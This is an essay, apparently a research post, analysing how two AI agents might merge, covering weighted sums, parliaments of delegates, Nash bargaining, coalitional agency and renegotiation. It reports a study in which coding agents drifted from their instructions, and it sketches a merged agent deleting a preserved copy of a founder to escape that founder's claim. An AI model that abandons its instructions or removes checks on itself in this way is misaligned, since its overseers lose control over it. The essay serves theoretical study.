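One reason the compromise could drift is that trained systems seem to drift towards values they already hold. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents instructions that favoured one value over another, then placed comments in the code that argued for the other value. When the instructions told GPT-5 mini to put efficiency before security, it broke them more often with each task, and by the ninth of twelve tasks it did so in every run. When they told it to put security first, it rarely broke them. In one test, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way and gave up privacy for usefulness. So each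 model seems to drift in a particular direction, but the direction differs between models.

This could matter even more over many generations. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed in 2007 that in a chain of certain idealized learners, each taught by the one before, the result eventually reflects the assumptions all the learners start with, whatever the first teacher believed. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) uses this design with language models, training each of ten generations from the same base model on the previous generation's text.

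Suppose the merged agent trains each successor from the same base system, and that system has a slight built-in preference for a 90-10 mix in favour of paperclips. The successor's weights are 99% what its predecessor had and 1% this preference. Starting from 50-50, A's weight after n generations is

90% − 40% × 0.99ⁿ

A's weight passes 75% after 98 generations and approaches 90%. If the founders had agreed on 30-70 in B's favour, the weights would still end up near 90-10, and the founding bargain would affect only how long the change took.

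A goal that is easier to measure could also gain weight over generations. Suppose the original agent values both products equally and trains its successor by scoring outcomes. The successor can count paperclips exactly, but half of the variation in its thumbtack measurements is error. If it fits the scores as well as it can, it will give the unreliable thumbtack measure only half of the proper weight, so paperclips now outweigh thumbtacks 2:1. If the next generation learns from this one's scores with equally poor measurements, the ratio becomes 4:1 and thumbtacks are no longer made. The agent could correct for this if it knew how large the errors were. That should be possible with thumbtacks, but it would be harder with something like beauty or fairness, so a founder with such a goal would be at greater risk of losing it.

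A goal that is simpler to state might have the same advantage, since a redesign has fewer clauses to get wrong. Each time a successor puts a complicated goal into its own words, it could lose some detail. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that text passed through a chain of language models usually became more distorted as the chain grew longer.

The choice of base system could also matter. Preferences passed most strongly between models with the same origin, so if the founders build the merged agent from A's network and A also supplies some of the training data, A's old preferences may transfer more easily than B's. Related traits might transfer too, since students also pick up clusters of traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026). B could insist on a base system that neither founder supplied, but that system would have leanings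 of its own.

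## Would the merged agent still contain the old sides?

If copying errors slowly remove a merged agent's interest in thumbtacks, no part of it will object, as long as the weighted sum is its only goal. In a merged agent with factions, B's faction would notice the shortage of thumbtacks and object, though A's faction would welcome it.

### Why founders might keep factions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks a weighted sum is too inflexible for founders who can't foresee every situation. One reader objected that founders would want a Pareto-optimal result, and that a weighted sum can reach any such result, with a lottery at the founding where necessary. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each spouse takes charge of some decisions and they can't always talk first, some of their choices will clash. They could avoid the clashes by letting one spouse decide everything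 while taking the other's wishes into account. Few people would accept that, because nothing would hold the deciding spouse to the bargain, so both keep some power and put up with the clashes.

Dai's secure joint construction is meant to remove this worry, since both founders watch the new agent being built. Ngo accepts that it could work for AIs whose code contains an explicit utility function. But if A's goals are spread through a neural network that nobody can interpret, the founders may have to combine their existing networks and add rules for settling disagreements. The new agent would then contain factions even if neither founder wanted them.

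### One site, three factories

Suppose the founders merge with a 60-40 split in A's favour, and the merged agent finds a site with room for one factory. Each founder judges an outcome by how many units of its own product are made.

| Factory | Paperclips (millions) | Thumbtacks (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip | 100 | 0 |
| Mixed | 55 | 55 |
| Thumbtack | 0 | 100 |

A weighted sum scores the three factories 60, 55 and 40, so the agent builds the paperclip factory. It would do the same on a thousand such sites, and B would get nothing from any of them.

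### A parliament of delegates

Philosophers have devised several ways for factions to share control, mostly for people unsure which moral theory is right. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that such a person could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Bostrom published a short summary in 2009. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a later forum post, invited readers to fill in the missing rules.

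In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) favour proportional-chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Before voting, delegates can trade votes, suggest new options and agree on compromises. In their example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The largest group of delegates, 40 of 100, prefers the pie, but the other 60 strongly oppose it, and 10 of those also strongly oppose the linguine. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on it.

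Applied to a merger, A would have 60 delegates and B 40. If they all vote for their own product, the site becomes a paperclip factory with probability 60% and a thumbtack factory with probability 40%, so A expects 60 million paperclips and B expects 40 million thumbtacks. They can do better with a deal. All of B's delegates and 40 of A's vote for the mixed factory, and A's other 20 vote for the paperclip factory:

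- A expects 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 55 = 64.
- B expects 0.8 × 55 = 44.

A's delegates would have no reason to offer this under ordinary majority voting, because they could win every vote, but the lottery gives B something to trade.

The founders also don't need to put U1 and U2 on a common scale, because the number of delegates sets each side's influence. B can't gain votes by treating every decision as a catastrophe. But if several decisions come up together, B can give way on the ones it cares about least.

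A lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost nobody supports. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins. In the example, the mixed factory wins and A gets 55, less than the 60 it expected with no deal. The proposal works in a thought experiment, where the theory can stipulate that the imaginary delegates never find out. Factions in a merged agent would be working programs with memories, so after enough rounds they would notice that the option with the most votes always wins, and A's 60 delegates would stop making deals. If a real lottery were held for each of a thousand sites, the same deal would yield about 64 billion paperclips and 44 billion thumbtacks.

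In the original model, a theory gains delegates when the person becomes more confident in it. A merged agent has no such confidence to track, unless the founders tie the number of delegates to how well each side predicts, as in Critch and Russell's rule. Otherwise the founding agreement sets the numbers, but delegates could change them if they were allowed to vote on them. If a delegate proposed giving A all the seats and A's 60 delegates supported it, the motion would have a 60% chance of passing. Even a motion with only one supporter would have a 63% chance of passing at least once in a hundred votes. Newberry and Ord leave the choice of which questions come to a vote to common sense, but the founders of a merged agent with factions would need a firm rule against votes on the number of seats.

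### Bargaining without votes

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replaced the votes with a calculation. They used a version of the Nash solution that allows for unequal parties. For a 60-40 merger, the agent would choose the option, or the lottery over options, with the largest value of

(U1 − d1)^0.6 × (U2 − d2)^0.4

where d1 and d2 are the disagreement utilities. If two factions with exponents of 0.3 share A's goal, their terms multiply together into the one with 0.6. So A's side gains nothing by copying itself, as it could under the ordinary Nash rule.

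In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a compromise gives each side 70% of the most it could get, and it is chosen for any split between 30-70 and 70-30. The mixed factory is a weaker compromise, and the result depends on the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that nothing determines this point, since the theories bargain only metaphorically. It could be the worst result available to each side, the lottery between the sides' favourites, or something outside the calculation, such as doing nothing.

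| Rule, with a 60-40 split | Chance of the paperclip factory | Chance of the mixed factory | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Delegates, no deal | 60% | 0% | 60 | 40 |
| Delegates, with the deal above | 20% | 80% | 64 | 44 |
| Nash, worst results as disagreement point | 11% | 89% | 60 | 48.9 |
| Nash, lottery as disagreement point | 21% | 79% | 64.4 | 43.6 |

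The worst-result version is also easy to manipulate. Suppose A's faction adds a fourth option, a plant that makes nothing and destroys 100 million of the thumbtacks B already has. Nobody wants it, but it lowers B's disagreement utility from 0 to −100, so even the paperclip factory now counts as a gain for B. The rule switches to the paperclip factory with certainty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar case, in which a charity's grant-maker receives a terrible application and should clearly decide as if it had never arrived. They suggest looking for the worst results only among Pareto-optimal options, which would make A's plant irrelevant. The exponents never change under this rule, so a faction that wants more influence has to change the list of options.

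A faction could also try to influence how the agent groups its decisions. In another of their examples, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She considers two theories equally likely. Under the first, reducing extinction risk matters most, and killing one person is slightly better than letting two die. Under the second, not killing matters most, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. If she makes the choices one at a time, under the rule she tosses a coin for each, and her expected score is 0 by both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. If she makes them together, she can let two die and give to extinction prevention, which scores 9 by both theories.

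The merged agent should bundle as many decisions as possible, but it can't bundle everything it will ever do. Newberry and Ord describe the same difficulty for their parliament. If the delegates vote on each decision separately, they can end up with a series of decisions that all of them like less than some other series. A single vote on a lifetime of decisions would avoid this, but it would be far too complicated to work out.

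Greaves and Cotton-Barratt at first tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to a weighted sum with a suitable normalization. Besides the grouping problem, they disliked that the bargaining rule treats dividing a budget 60-40 as equally good as staking all of it on a 60-40 lottery, since people who want to divide a budget usually disagree. In the published article, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they called it an open question which approach was better.

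A simpler arrangement gives the factions resources instead of votes. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explored a version in which each moral theory gets a share of a person's resources proportional to the person's credence in it, and the theories then trade. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant later developed a model that also aims at proportional shares, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, and noted that philanthropists already divide billions of dollars in roughly this way. With a hundred factory sites, A's faction would own 60 and B's 40, and they could trade until there were about 20 paperclip factories and 80 mixed ones. The shares would then change whenever one faction invested more than the other, even if no one proposed a change. It is unclear what the founders would gain by merging this way, since they could have kept their own sites and traded from the start.

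### Fairness and the independence axiom

Scott Garrabrant argues that a single rational agent should choose by something close to the Nash product. He calls this geometric rationality, because it multiplies the utilities of the agent's parts where the usual theory adds them. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, he accepts that this means giving up the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. The axiom requires that an agent who likes two prospects equally still likes them equally after the same chance of a third prospect is mixed into both.

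Suppose the mixed factory isn't available and the disagreement point is zero for both sides. Either remaining factory gives one side nothing, so both score 0 and the agent is indifferent between them. Now mix a 60% chance of the paperclip factory into each. The paperclip factory becomes a paperclip factory for certain, and the thumbtack factory becomes a 60-40 lottery. Independence requires the agent to remain indifferent, but the lottery scores

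60^0.6 × 40^0.4 ≈ 51

and the agent strongly prefers it. For Garrabrant this is a reason to drop the axiom, since agents should be able to commit themselves to fairness between their parts.

*On The Independence Axiom*, another forum post, describes the first three conditions as relatively uncontroversial and the fourth as contributing most to the result. It also repeats the standard warning that an agent that breaks the conditions can become a money pump, which pays over and over and ends up where it started. In the factory example, once the draw picks paperclips, that result scores 0 again, and the agent would pay for another draw, and then another. To avoid this, it has to treat the first draw as binding and keep judging its options as it did before the draw.

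One could also say that the agent obeys all four conditions but cares about fair procedure, so that "a paperclip factory after a fair draw" counts as a different outcome from "a paperclip factory". Its utility function then has to take account of how each result came about. Under either description, the 60 and 40 are part of how the agent ranks its options, and it has the usual reason to protect them. It doesn't need a separate faction for B that could propose a change. With all three factories available, it chooses the same lottery as the Nash rule, with an 11% chance of the paperclip factory.

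### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo calls his own proposal coalitional agency. In his view, an agent consists of subagents that compete and cooperate, and each of those may consist of smaller ones. He looks for rules under which every subagent does best by behaving honestly. A familiar example is the way children share a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. For a whole agent he suggests three mechanisms:

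- *Predictions* come from a market, where subagents buy and sell shares in statements about the future. A subagent that spots a mistake in the prices can profit by correcting it.
- *Actions* come from an auction. A complicated plan works only if one subagent controls all its steps, so subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward for it.
- *Values* come from a vote, because no later observation shows who was right about what to value. Ngo favours Newberry and Ord's lottery method, and would judge a plan by how closely its results match the votes.

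At the factory site, suppose the delegates make the 80-20 deal and a plan's reward is its result's share of the vote. A subagent that plans to build the mixed factory can earn up to 80 points, and the paperclip planner can earn 20. If the market gives the mixed design a 95% chance of working, its planner can bid up to 76 and wins the auction. If the market gives it only a 15% chance, its planner can bid at most 12, and the agent builds the paperclip factory.

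Influence therefore shifts with every decision, without anyone proposing the change. Subagents that predict well get richer, and those that bid too much lose money. Ngo takes Critch's result about shifting weights to suggest that founders who bargain over procedures would choose something like a prediction market. If money could also buy votes on values, the founder with the better forecasters would gradually take over the goals as well. Founders who wanted a lasting 60-40 split would have to prevent subagents from buying those votes.

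*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests that subagents could compensate each other with weight. B's faction might accept a paperclip factory today in return for an extra point of weight in all later decisions. Both sides would have to consent to any change in weights, though an impatient faction could give up future influence for very little in return.

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have built small learning programs from parts that bid against each other. They proved that in one recent design, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, self-interested parts can together produce the best possible behaviour. But those parts all earned their money from a single source of reward, whereas A's and B's factions would disagree about what deserves a reward. Ngo describes his own scheme as vague and tentative.

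One critic suspected that such a coalition would be unstable, because the subagents could pick a leader at random and become an ordinary single-minded agent. Ngo replied that this would waste most of the gains from cooperation. At the factory site, a random leader gives A 60 and B 40, while their deal gives A 64 and B 44. Ngo also conceded that coalitions can collapse, as democracies sometimes fall into dictatorship.

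### Looking for factions inside a neural network

If two founders combine neural networks, it may not be obvious whether the result has factions. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, studied this mathematically. In their model, an agent is a list of probabilities for the outcomes it might bring about, and the agent values each outcome at the logarithm of its probability. A language model chooses its next word by adding up scores and converting them into probabilities, and adding scores has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. So they combine agents by multiplication. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merged agent's probability for an outcome is proportional to

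(A's probability)^0.6 × (B's probability)^0.4

Economists and statisticians call this a logarithmic pool. Lee and colleagues asked when every part values what the pool does more than what that part would do alone.

With only two possible outcomes, A and B can't both gain from the pool. The pool's probability for paperclips always lies between A's and B's. Suppose A's is higher. The pool then makes paperclips less likely than A would, so A gains only if it favours thumbtacks. The pool also makes paperclips more likely than B would, so B gains only if it favours paperclips. But if A favours thumbtacks, so does B, because B gives paperclips an even lower probability. Averaging the probabilities instead of multiplying them fails for any number of outcomes. An average amounts to letting a randomly chosen part decide, much like the delegates' lottery without any deals.

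With three or more outcomes and a logarithmic pool, every agent can gain from merging. Suppose A acting alone would build the mixed factory 90% of the time, the paperclip factory 8% and the thumbtack factory 2%, and B's figures are the same except that the last two are swapped. The merged agent would build the mixed factory about 92% of the time. A's expected value would rise from −0.375 to −0.354 and B's from −0.375 to −0.370. These gains depend on how similar the two agents already are. If A would build the paperclip factory 50% of the time, the mixed one 40% and the thumbtack one 10%, and B's paperclip and thumbtack figures were swapped, pooling would leave both worse off.

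This test is stricter than founders need, because it compares the pool with sole control of the outcome. A founder deciding whether to merge would compare the pool with a world that still contains the rival, and might accept a pool that fails the test.

Two other theorems in the same work make it hard to find the founders in a finished network. Any agent in this model can be divided into as many different subagents as one likes. And if some parts are chosen in advance, such as A's and B's original probabilities, two or more others can always be added so that the whole set pools to exactly that agent. An inspector could therefore describe any network as containing A and B. To show that it really contains factions, the inspector would need evidence about how the network works inside, such as a component that reliably pushes towards thumbtacks even when circumstances change.

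### Can anyone predict what a divided agent will do?

Ngo accepts that decision procedures are hard to reason about. An expected-utility maximizer does whatever it expects to serve its goals best, while a decision procedure may have no goals or beliefs of its own, even though its subagents do. In the factory example, an observer who knows the weights and each factory's output can predict which factory a weighted sum will favor. With delegates, any deal that leaves between 12 and 27 of A's delegates voting for the paperclip factory is better for both sides than no deal, so B could expect anything from 40 to 48 million thumbtacks. To predict the result, the observer would also need to know how well each side bargains. Ngo hopes his scheme would partly solve this, because one could treat the market prices as the agent's beliefs and the vote results as its goals.

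He argues that the difficulty is worth accepting because founders can't list every situation in advance, but they can agree on a way of deciding that will work in situations they never imagined. Suppose the founders whose resources grew from 2 units to 100 had set up a parliament with 50 delegates each, instead of the fixed weights that left B with 0.855 units. If no one makes a deal, the lottery gives all 100 units to one side or the other. B, with its diminishing returns, would accept a guaranteed 9 units instead, and A would accept any split that leaves it 50, so they would settle on giving B somewhere between 9 and 50 units. They could reach this deal without having foreseen the growth, but the range is very wide because the delegates have the same freedom to bargain that made the factory hard to predict.

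A weighted sum also gives an answer in every new situation, as long as both utility functions apply to it. Ngo's argument is more convincing when they don't, for example after the agent's concepts change. One subagent might propose a clever plan in terms that another can't follow, but the second could still object that such plans usually fail. He thinks a single unified agent would do as well only if it could plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess, an ability he places well beyond superintelligence. His argument assumes that the older factions' rules of thumb are still useful in a world the founders never saw.

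Another reader suggested that a single agent could benefit from factions without being built from them, by working out what a coalition of A and B would endorse and then doing that. Its goal would be to follow this simulated parliament, and it would protect that goal as it would any other. The simulated delegates would hold no real power. If the agent restarted them for every decision, they would never learn that the lottery was a pretence, so Newberry and Ord's trick would work after all. The founders would again be relying on one check of one agent, and they would have to make sure it simulates both sides fairly.

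## After merging, does either side have anything left to bargain with?

A side that regrets the terms of a merger could propose a change that the other side would also prefer, or threaten something that the other side would dislike more than giving way. A proposal works only if the compromise is inefficient, and a threat works only if the side making it still has some power.

### Changes that everyone would want

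Economists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties will never all want to replace it. The idea comes from a puzzle about agreements that rest on threats. Ray's lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006) give an example in which two people play the following game twice and add up their scores. Each cell lists player 1's score first.

| | Player 2 chooses high | Player 2 chooses middle | Player 2 chooses low |
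|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses high** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses middle** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses low** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players would like to play high in the first round, but each could then gain a point by switching to middle. So they agree to play middle in round two if both play high in round one, and low if either cheats. Honest play brings 4 + 3 = 7 and cheating brings 5 + 1 = 6, so this threat deters cheating as long as they can't talk between rounds. If they can, the cheat will point out that playing low hurts them both, and the victim has no reason to insist on it. Cheating then brings 5 + 3 = 8, so neither can trust the other to play high, and they end up with 3 + 3 = 6 each.

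Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, looked for threats that survive renegotiation. An infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma might give each player 2 points per round for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. A threat to defect forever after any cheating is empty, because both players would rather forgive and return to 2 each. A better punishment makes the cheat cooperate for a few rounds while the victim defects. The victim has no reason to forgive while getting 3 per round, and the cheat accepts −1 for a while because refusing would restart the punishment.

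Farrell and Maskin call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both players like less than another situation the same agreement allows. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same definition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*. The definition is easy to meet, since even an agreement to always defect satisfies it. The strong version also requires that no other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement be better for both players at any stage. Sometimes no agreement meets this requirement, as with two patient firms that compete on price. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a faulty step in Farrell and Maskin's proof about the weak version and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.

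Suppose the factions of a merged agent hold each other to the compromise by threats, and they agree that if either grabs extra ore, both ore fields will shut down. After a grab, both factions would rather keep the fields running, so the threat isn't credible unless the shutdown is automatic and neither can stop it. A rule that gives the grabber's ore to the other faction for a century would hold up better, because the injured faction would want it enforced.

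A merged agent with a single goal needs no threats, and its founding plan is hard to improve for both founders at once. Suppose that in some later situation both founders, if they still existed, would prefer a different course. If they had thought this situation possible, they could have written that course into the plan and both would have expected more from the merger, so the original plan was not Pareto-optimal. A Pareto-optimal plan therefore stays Pareto-optimal after anything the founders thought possible, provided that they would update their beliefs and discount the future as they had expected to. For example, when Bob sees that the cake is red, he would like to cancel the bet about its colour, but Alice would not.

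Surprises have a different effect if the agreement fixes actions instead of goals. Suppose A and B agreed that the North field would make 6 billion paperclips and the South field 6 billion thumbtacks. Then an unexpected discovery lets the North make 9 billion thumbtacks and the South 9 billion paperclips. Both founders would gain from swapping the fields. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their goals would swap them without asking anyone. An agent that must follow the agreement as written would keep making 6 billion of each, a third less than each founder could have had.

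If the merged agent maximizes a weighted sum of its founders' goals, any later change that helps one founder will almost always hurt the other, so a founder that wants such a change would have to threaten the other to get it.

### What is left to threaten with

When A and B first bargained over the ore, neither would have signed for less than the 4 billion it could make alone.

After a full merger, neither side can refuse, because A and B have shut down and the merged agent controls all the ore. When the new process reaches the South field and the agent switches to (14, 0), B would have done better alone. But B no longer exists to take back its half-fields, and no part of the merged agent has the goal of reclaiming them.

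The founders could tell the merged agent to bargain again on B's behalf, but they would have to say what each side gets if these imaginary talks fail. That could be (4, 4), as at the founding; (7, 4), if A's own use of the new process counts; or (0, 0), because neither founder owns anything any more.

A has also lost its threats, so it can't use the fear of war to extract concessions from B after the merger. That may be a large benefit. The LessWrong user cousin_it thinks the hardest part of bargaining theory is distinguishing bargaining from extortion.

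Several arrangements would give a side something to threaten with again:

- *Separable hardware.* Under Dai's alternative design, the agents stay separate and each adopts the shared goal. If the machines that run B's half-fields ever returned to B's old goal, they could leave and make 4 billion thumbtacks by themselves.
- *A veto.* Suppose A owned three quarters of each field and the founders agreed on (6⅔, 4). If B's faction can block all production, a refusal leaves both sides with nothing, and the Nash solution from (0, 0) is (6, 6). The veto gains B 2 billion thumbtacks and cancels the advantage that A brought to the merger.
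- *Control of a key function.* Suppose the founders own equal halves and B's faction alone can supply power to the North field, which makes the paperclips. Cutting the power would leave (0, 6). The Nash solution from there is (3, 7), so A's side loses half its paperclips.
- *A preserved copy.* A stored copy of B could complain but not bargain, unless the founding agreement also gave it the right to take B's half-fields back. With that right, it could turn (14, 0) into (7, 4).

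With equal weights, the merged agent scores (14, 0) at 14 and (7, 4) at 11, so it would gain by deleting the copy before anyone woke it. The founders could prevent this only by making the right to leave part of the agent's goal.

B might want one of these arrangements as insurance against the new process. But B's faction could also use it to demand more than the founders agreed to, as it does with the veto and the power supply, and A would take that into account when it set its terms for merging.

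### The dispute over a coin toss

Ngo, cousin_it and Dai disagree mainly about whether a merger really leaves no separate party behind. They discuss two agents, Alice and Bob, who each want all the cake and value every slice equally. No weighting of their goals would reliably make a merged agent share the cake, so a fair merger has to toss a coin and give the winner all of it.

Ngo objects that whoever loses the toss will have a strong incentive to go back on the deal. Cousin_it replies that rational agents would replace any arrangement that isn't Pareto-optimal with a better one, which here means accepting the lottery. Dai adds that Alice and Bob could use secure joint construction to build an agent that carries out the lottery.

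The order of events decides whether the loser can do anything. Suppose there are 100 slices, and by fighting each could secure 45:

| | If it merges | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent, before the toss | 50 (expected) | 45 |
| The loser, if they toss before handing over | 0 | 45 |
| The loser, if they hand over before the toss | 0 | No longer able to refuse |

Cousin_it's version follows the last row. The new AI tosses the coin when it starts running and then pursues one goal forever. Alice and Bob have shut down by then, so neither can renege.

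One reader suggested that, instead of tossing a coin, Alice and Bob keep equal weights and have the merged agent give each cake to whoever takes fewer resources to serve. If neither knows in advance who that will be, each expects slightly more than half. But if it is always Alice, Bob gets nothing, as he would if he lost the toss. Ngo answered that the scheme fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal.

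Ngo and cousin_it disagree about what founders can build. Cousin_it splits any conflict into choosing an outcome and enforcing it, and he thinks enforcement will be easy enough for AIs because they can inspect source code or build a successor together. If so, founders can create any agent they can describe, with no part of themselves remaining outside it. Ngo has in mind founders whose neural networks can't be read, and who can only combine themselves as they already are. The losing side then keeps running inside the merged agent, with skills the winner needs and a reason to stop cooperating.

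Another participant thought AIs might find ways to open their internals to each other on agreed terms. They compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies alone. If a flock of geese set off one side's radar alarm, its spies in the other country could report that no attack was coming.

The disagreement depends on whether future AIs can hand over all their power when they merge, which is a technical question that no general argument about rationality can settle. If Alice and Bob can, cousin_it is right and the lottery is safe. If each keeps some power, the lottery isn't really available, because the loser would not abide by the result. Their best option is then the best agreement that neither side would abandon.

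### Agreements that a side can leave

Economists have studied such agreements among farming families who help each other through bad years. No court enforces the help, so a family with a good harvest may be tempted to keep all of it. Each household therefore has a participation constraint, which means that it must expect at least as much from staying as from leaving. In *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) proved that, under the best arrangement two households can sustain, they keep their previous terms as long as neither wants to leave. If one does, they change the terms by the smallest amount that persuades it to stay.

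Suppose a merged agent with two factions produces 100 units, and the founders agree on 60 for A's side and 40 for B's. The amount each side could get alone then changes several times. Each change is a surprise, and both sides expect it to last.

| | A alone | B alone | Split under the smallest-change rule | Split if they repeat the Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 40 | 20 | 60-40 | 60-40 |
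| B's prospects improve | 35 | 50 | 50-50 | 42.5-57.5 |
| Prospects return to their old values | 40 | 20 | 50-50 | 60-40 |
| A's prospects improve | 55 | 30 | 55-45 | 62.5-37.5 |
| Both improve | 60 | 45 | None possible | None possible |

In the second row, B's faction would leave rather than accept 40, so the split moves to 50-50 and stops there. Repeating the Nash bargain would give B another 7.5 units, because it also divides the gain from staying together (100 − 35 − 50 = 15) equally. B can't get those units just by threatening to leave, because A's faction knows that B would rather stay with 51 units than leave. To get 57.5, B's faction would need the power to halt production during the talks, which amounts to a veto.

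The third row shows that the split depends on history. B's advantage is gone, but the split stays at 50-50 because A's faction can't do better than 50 by leaving. An older version of the model, by the economists Stephen Coate and Martin Ravallion, would return to 60-40. Ligon and colleagues showed that the households do better when past help counts. A family with a good harvest will give more today if giving earns it a lasting claim on the other family, which makes the help partly a loan. The researchers note that the same analysis covers two political parties that take turns in power, where a party's share depends on its past support as well as its present strength.

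Ending the arrangement for good would hurt both households, so the threat to do it seems no more credible than the threat to play low in Ray's game. Ligon and colleagues point out that the households don't need this threat, because a household that breaks the agreement can instead stay in on the worst terms it would accept. The other household then has the best terms it can get, so it won't agree to change them.

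The founders could avoid later changes by choosing a split that neither side would ever gain by leaving. If A's side could never get more than 50 alone and B's never more than 45, any split between 50-50 and 55-45 would work. If the founders started at 60-40 instead, the split would move to 55-45 the first time B's prospects alone reached 45, and would then stay there. Kocherlakota's *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing Without Commitment* (1996) found that whether sharing settles permanently depends on patience. Sufficiently patient people share their risks fully in the long run, while less patient people never do. Ligon and colleagues add that heavy enough penalties for leaving make any full-sharing arrangement last.

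Whether such a change counts as drift depends on what the founders wrote. If a faction extracts it with a threat the founders never mentioned, it is drift. If the founders adopted the smallest-change rule at the start, it is a planned weight change, and the factions don't need to make threats.

### Evidence from villages and marriages

Ligon and colleagues tested their model on records of income and consumption from three Indian villages. A family's consumption depended on its own income even after accounting for the village total, which would not have happened if the villagers had insured each other fully. The smallest-change rule predicted consumption better than full insurance did in all three villages, and better than the Coate-Ravallion version. It fully accounted for how consumption responded to income over time. It was worse at explaining which families consumed more on average, since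 wealthier families consumed less than it predicted.

Marriage is closer to a merger, because two people pool their resources for an indefinite time. If a couple fully committed at the wedding, they would keep weighing each other's wishes as they had agreed then. An unexpected pay rise for one spouse would make the household richer but would not give that spouse more say. In *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, Mazzocco (2007) used data on American households' spending to compare this model with one in which the couple can't commit. He rejected full commitment, so the weights on each spouse's wishes seem to change after the wedding.

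That finding doesn't show how far they move. Spouses might change the terms only when one of them would otherwise leave, or they might renegotiate whenever their circumstances change. *Commitment in intertemporal household consumption* (2010) built on Mazzocco's work by developing tests that allow for degrees of commitment between the two extremes.

Couples may also seem to change their minds for a reason unrelated to leaving. Jackson and Yariv's theorem implies that if spouses differ in patience, the household can reverse its plans even when each spouse is consistent. *Consume now or later?* tested this explanation on household purchases. Once it allowed for limited differences in patience within couples, it could account for the choices of 98.4% of the sample without assuming that any individual was inconsistent. But the data covered only a short period, and a flexible model can easily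 fit a few observations per household, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

Spouses keep their own bodies, skills and earnings and can usually divorce, and villagers keep their own fields. These findings are therefore relevant to mergers whose factions could survive alone, and they suggest that the weights set at such a merger would shift with each side's prospects. We can infer little from them about an agent that has a single goal and no factions that could leave.

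### When would a merged agent split?

The last row of the table shows re-fragmentation. When A's side could get 60 units alone and B's side 45, no division of 100 units satisfies both, so the merged agent breaks up.

It is odd that the two could ever add up to more than 100. A merged agent can do anything that its parts could do separately, so if nothing else changed, its total would be at least 105. There are three likely explanations:

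- *Staying together is costly.* The factions might spend resources watching each other, blocking each other's plans or waiting for votes. Dai compared trade with merger by their overheads, and the comparison could turn against merger later.
- *An outsider makes an offer.* A third agent that also likes thumbtacks might promise B's faction more than it gets inside.
- *The factions are overconfident.* Suppose a fight would destroy 10 of the 100 units and the winner would take the rest. If each faction thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects 0.6 × 90 = 54, and their expectations add up to 108.

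In Scott Alexander's story, the two superintelligences avoid the last problem by agreeing on the odds before they merge. Factions could later disagree, though the prediction market in Ngo's coalitional agency might bring their forecasts back together. They could also bet on the disagreement and give the better forecaster more weight, but only if the loser couldn't leave.

Founders can make a split less likely by making it unprofitable. If they mix the hardware so thoroughly that neither faction could run a field alone, the last row can arise only from a fight, not from production. They could also have each faction post a bond that it forfeits if it leaves. Ligon and colleagues discuss a related possibility, in which households can store goods. Storage lets a household post a bond, but it also makes life alone more comfortable, so it can either strengthen or weaken cooperation overall.

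An agent with a single compromise goal might still run copies of itself on many machines, perhaps far apart. The copies would have no reason to separate while they shared that goal. But copying errors could give them different weights, and so a reason to separate, and each would then have its own hardware to bargain with.

### Three or more factions

With two factions, a change that hurts one of them requires a threat by the other, but with three, two can join against the third. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their own definitions were right for more than two players, because a smaller group might renegotiate without the others.

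In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied this danger in groups that rule without a constitution, such as military juntas. Each member has some power, and any coalition with more than half of the total can oust everyone else. Nobody can make a binding promise about what happens next.

Suppose three factions have powers of 5, 4 and 3. Any two of them could oust the third. But once only two remain, the stronger can oust the weaker, so the weaker partner in any plot expects to be ousted next and refuses to join. All three therefore stay. If there is also a fourth faction with a power of 2, the other three can oust it safely, because they know that none of them will be ousted afterwards.

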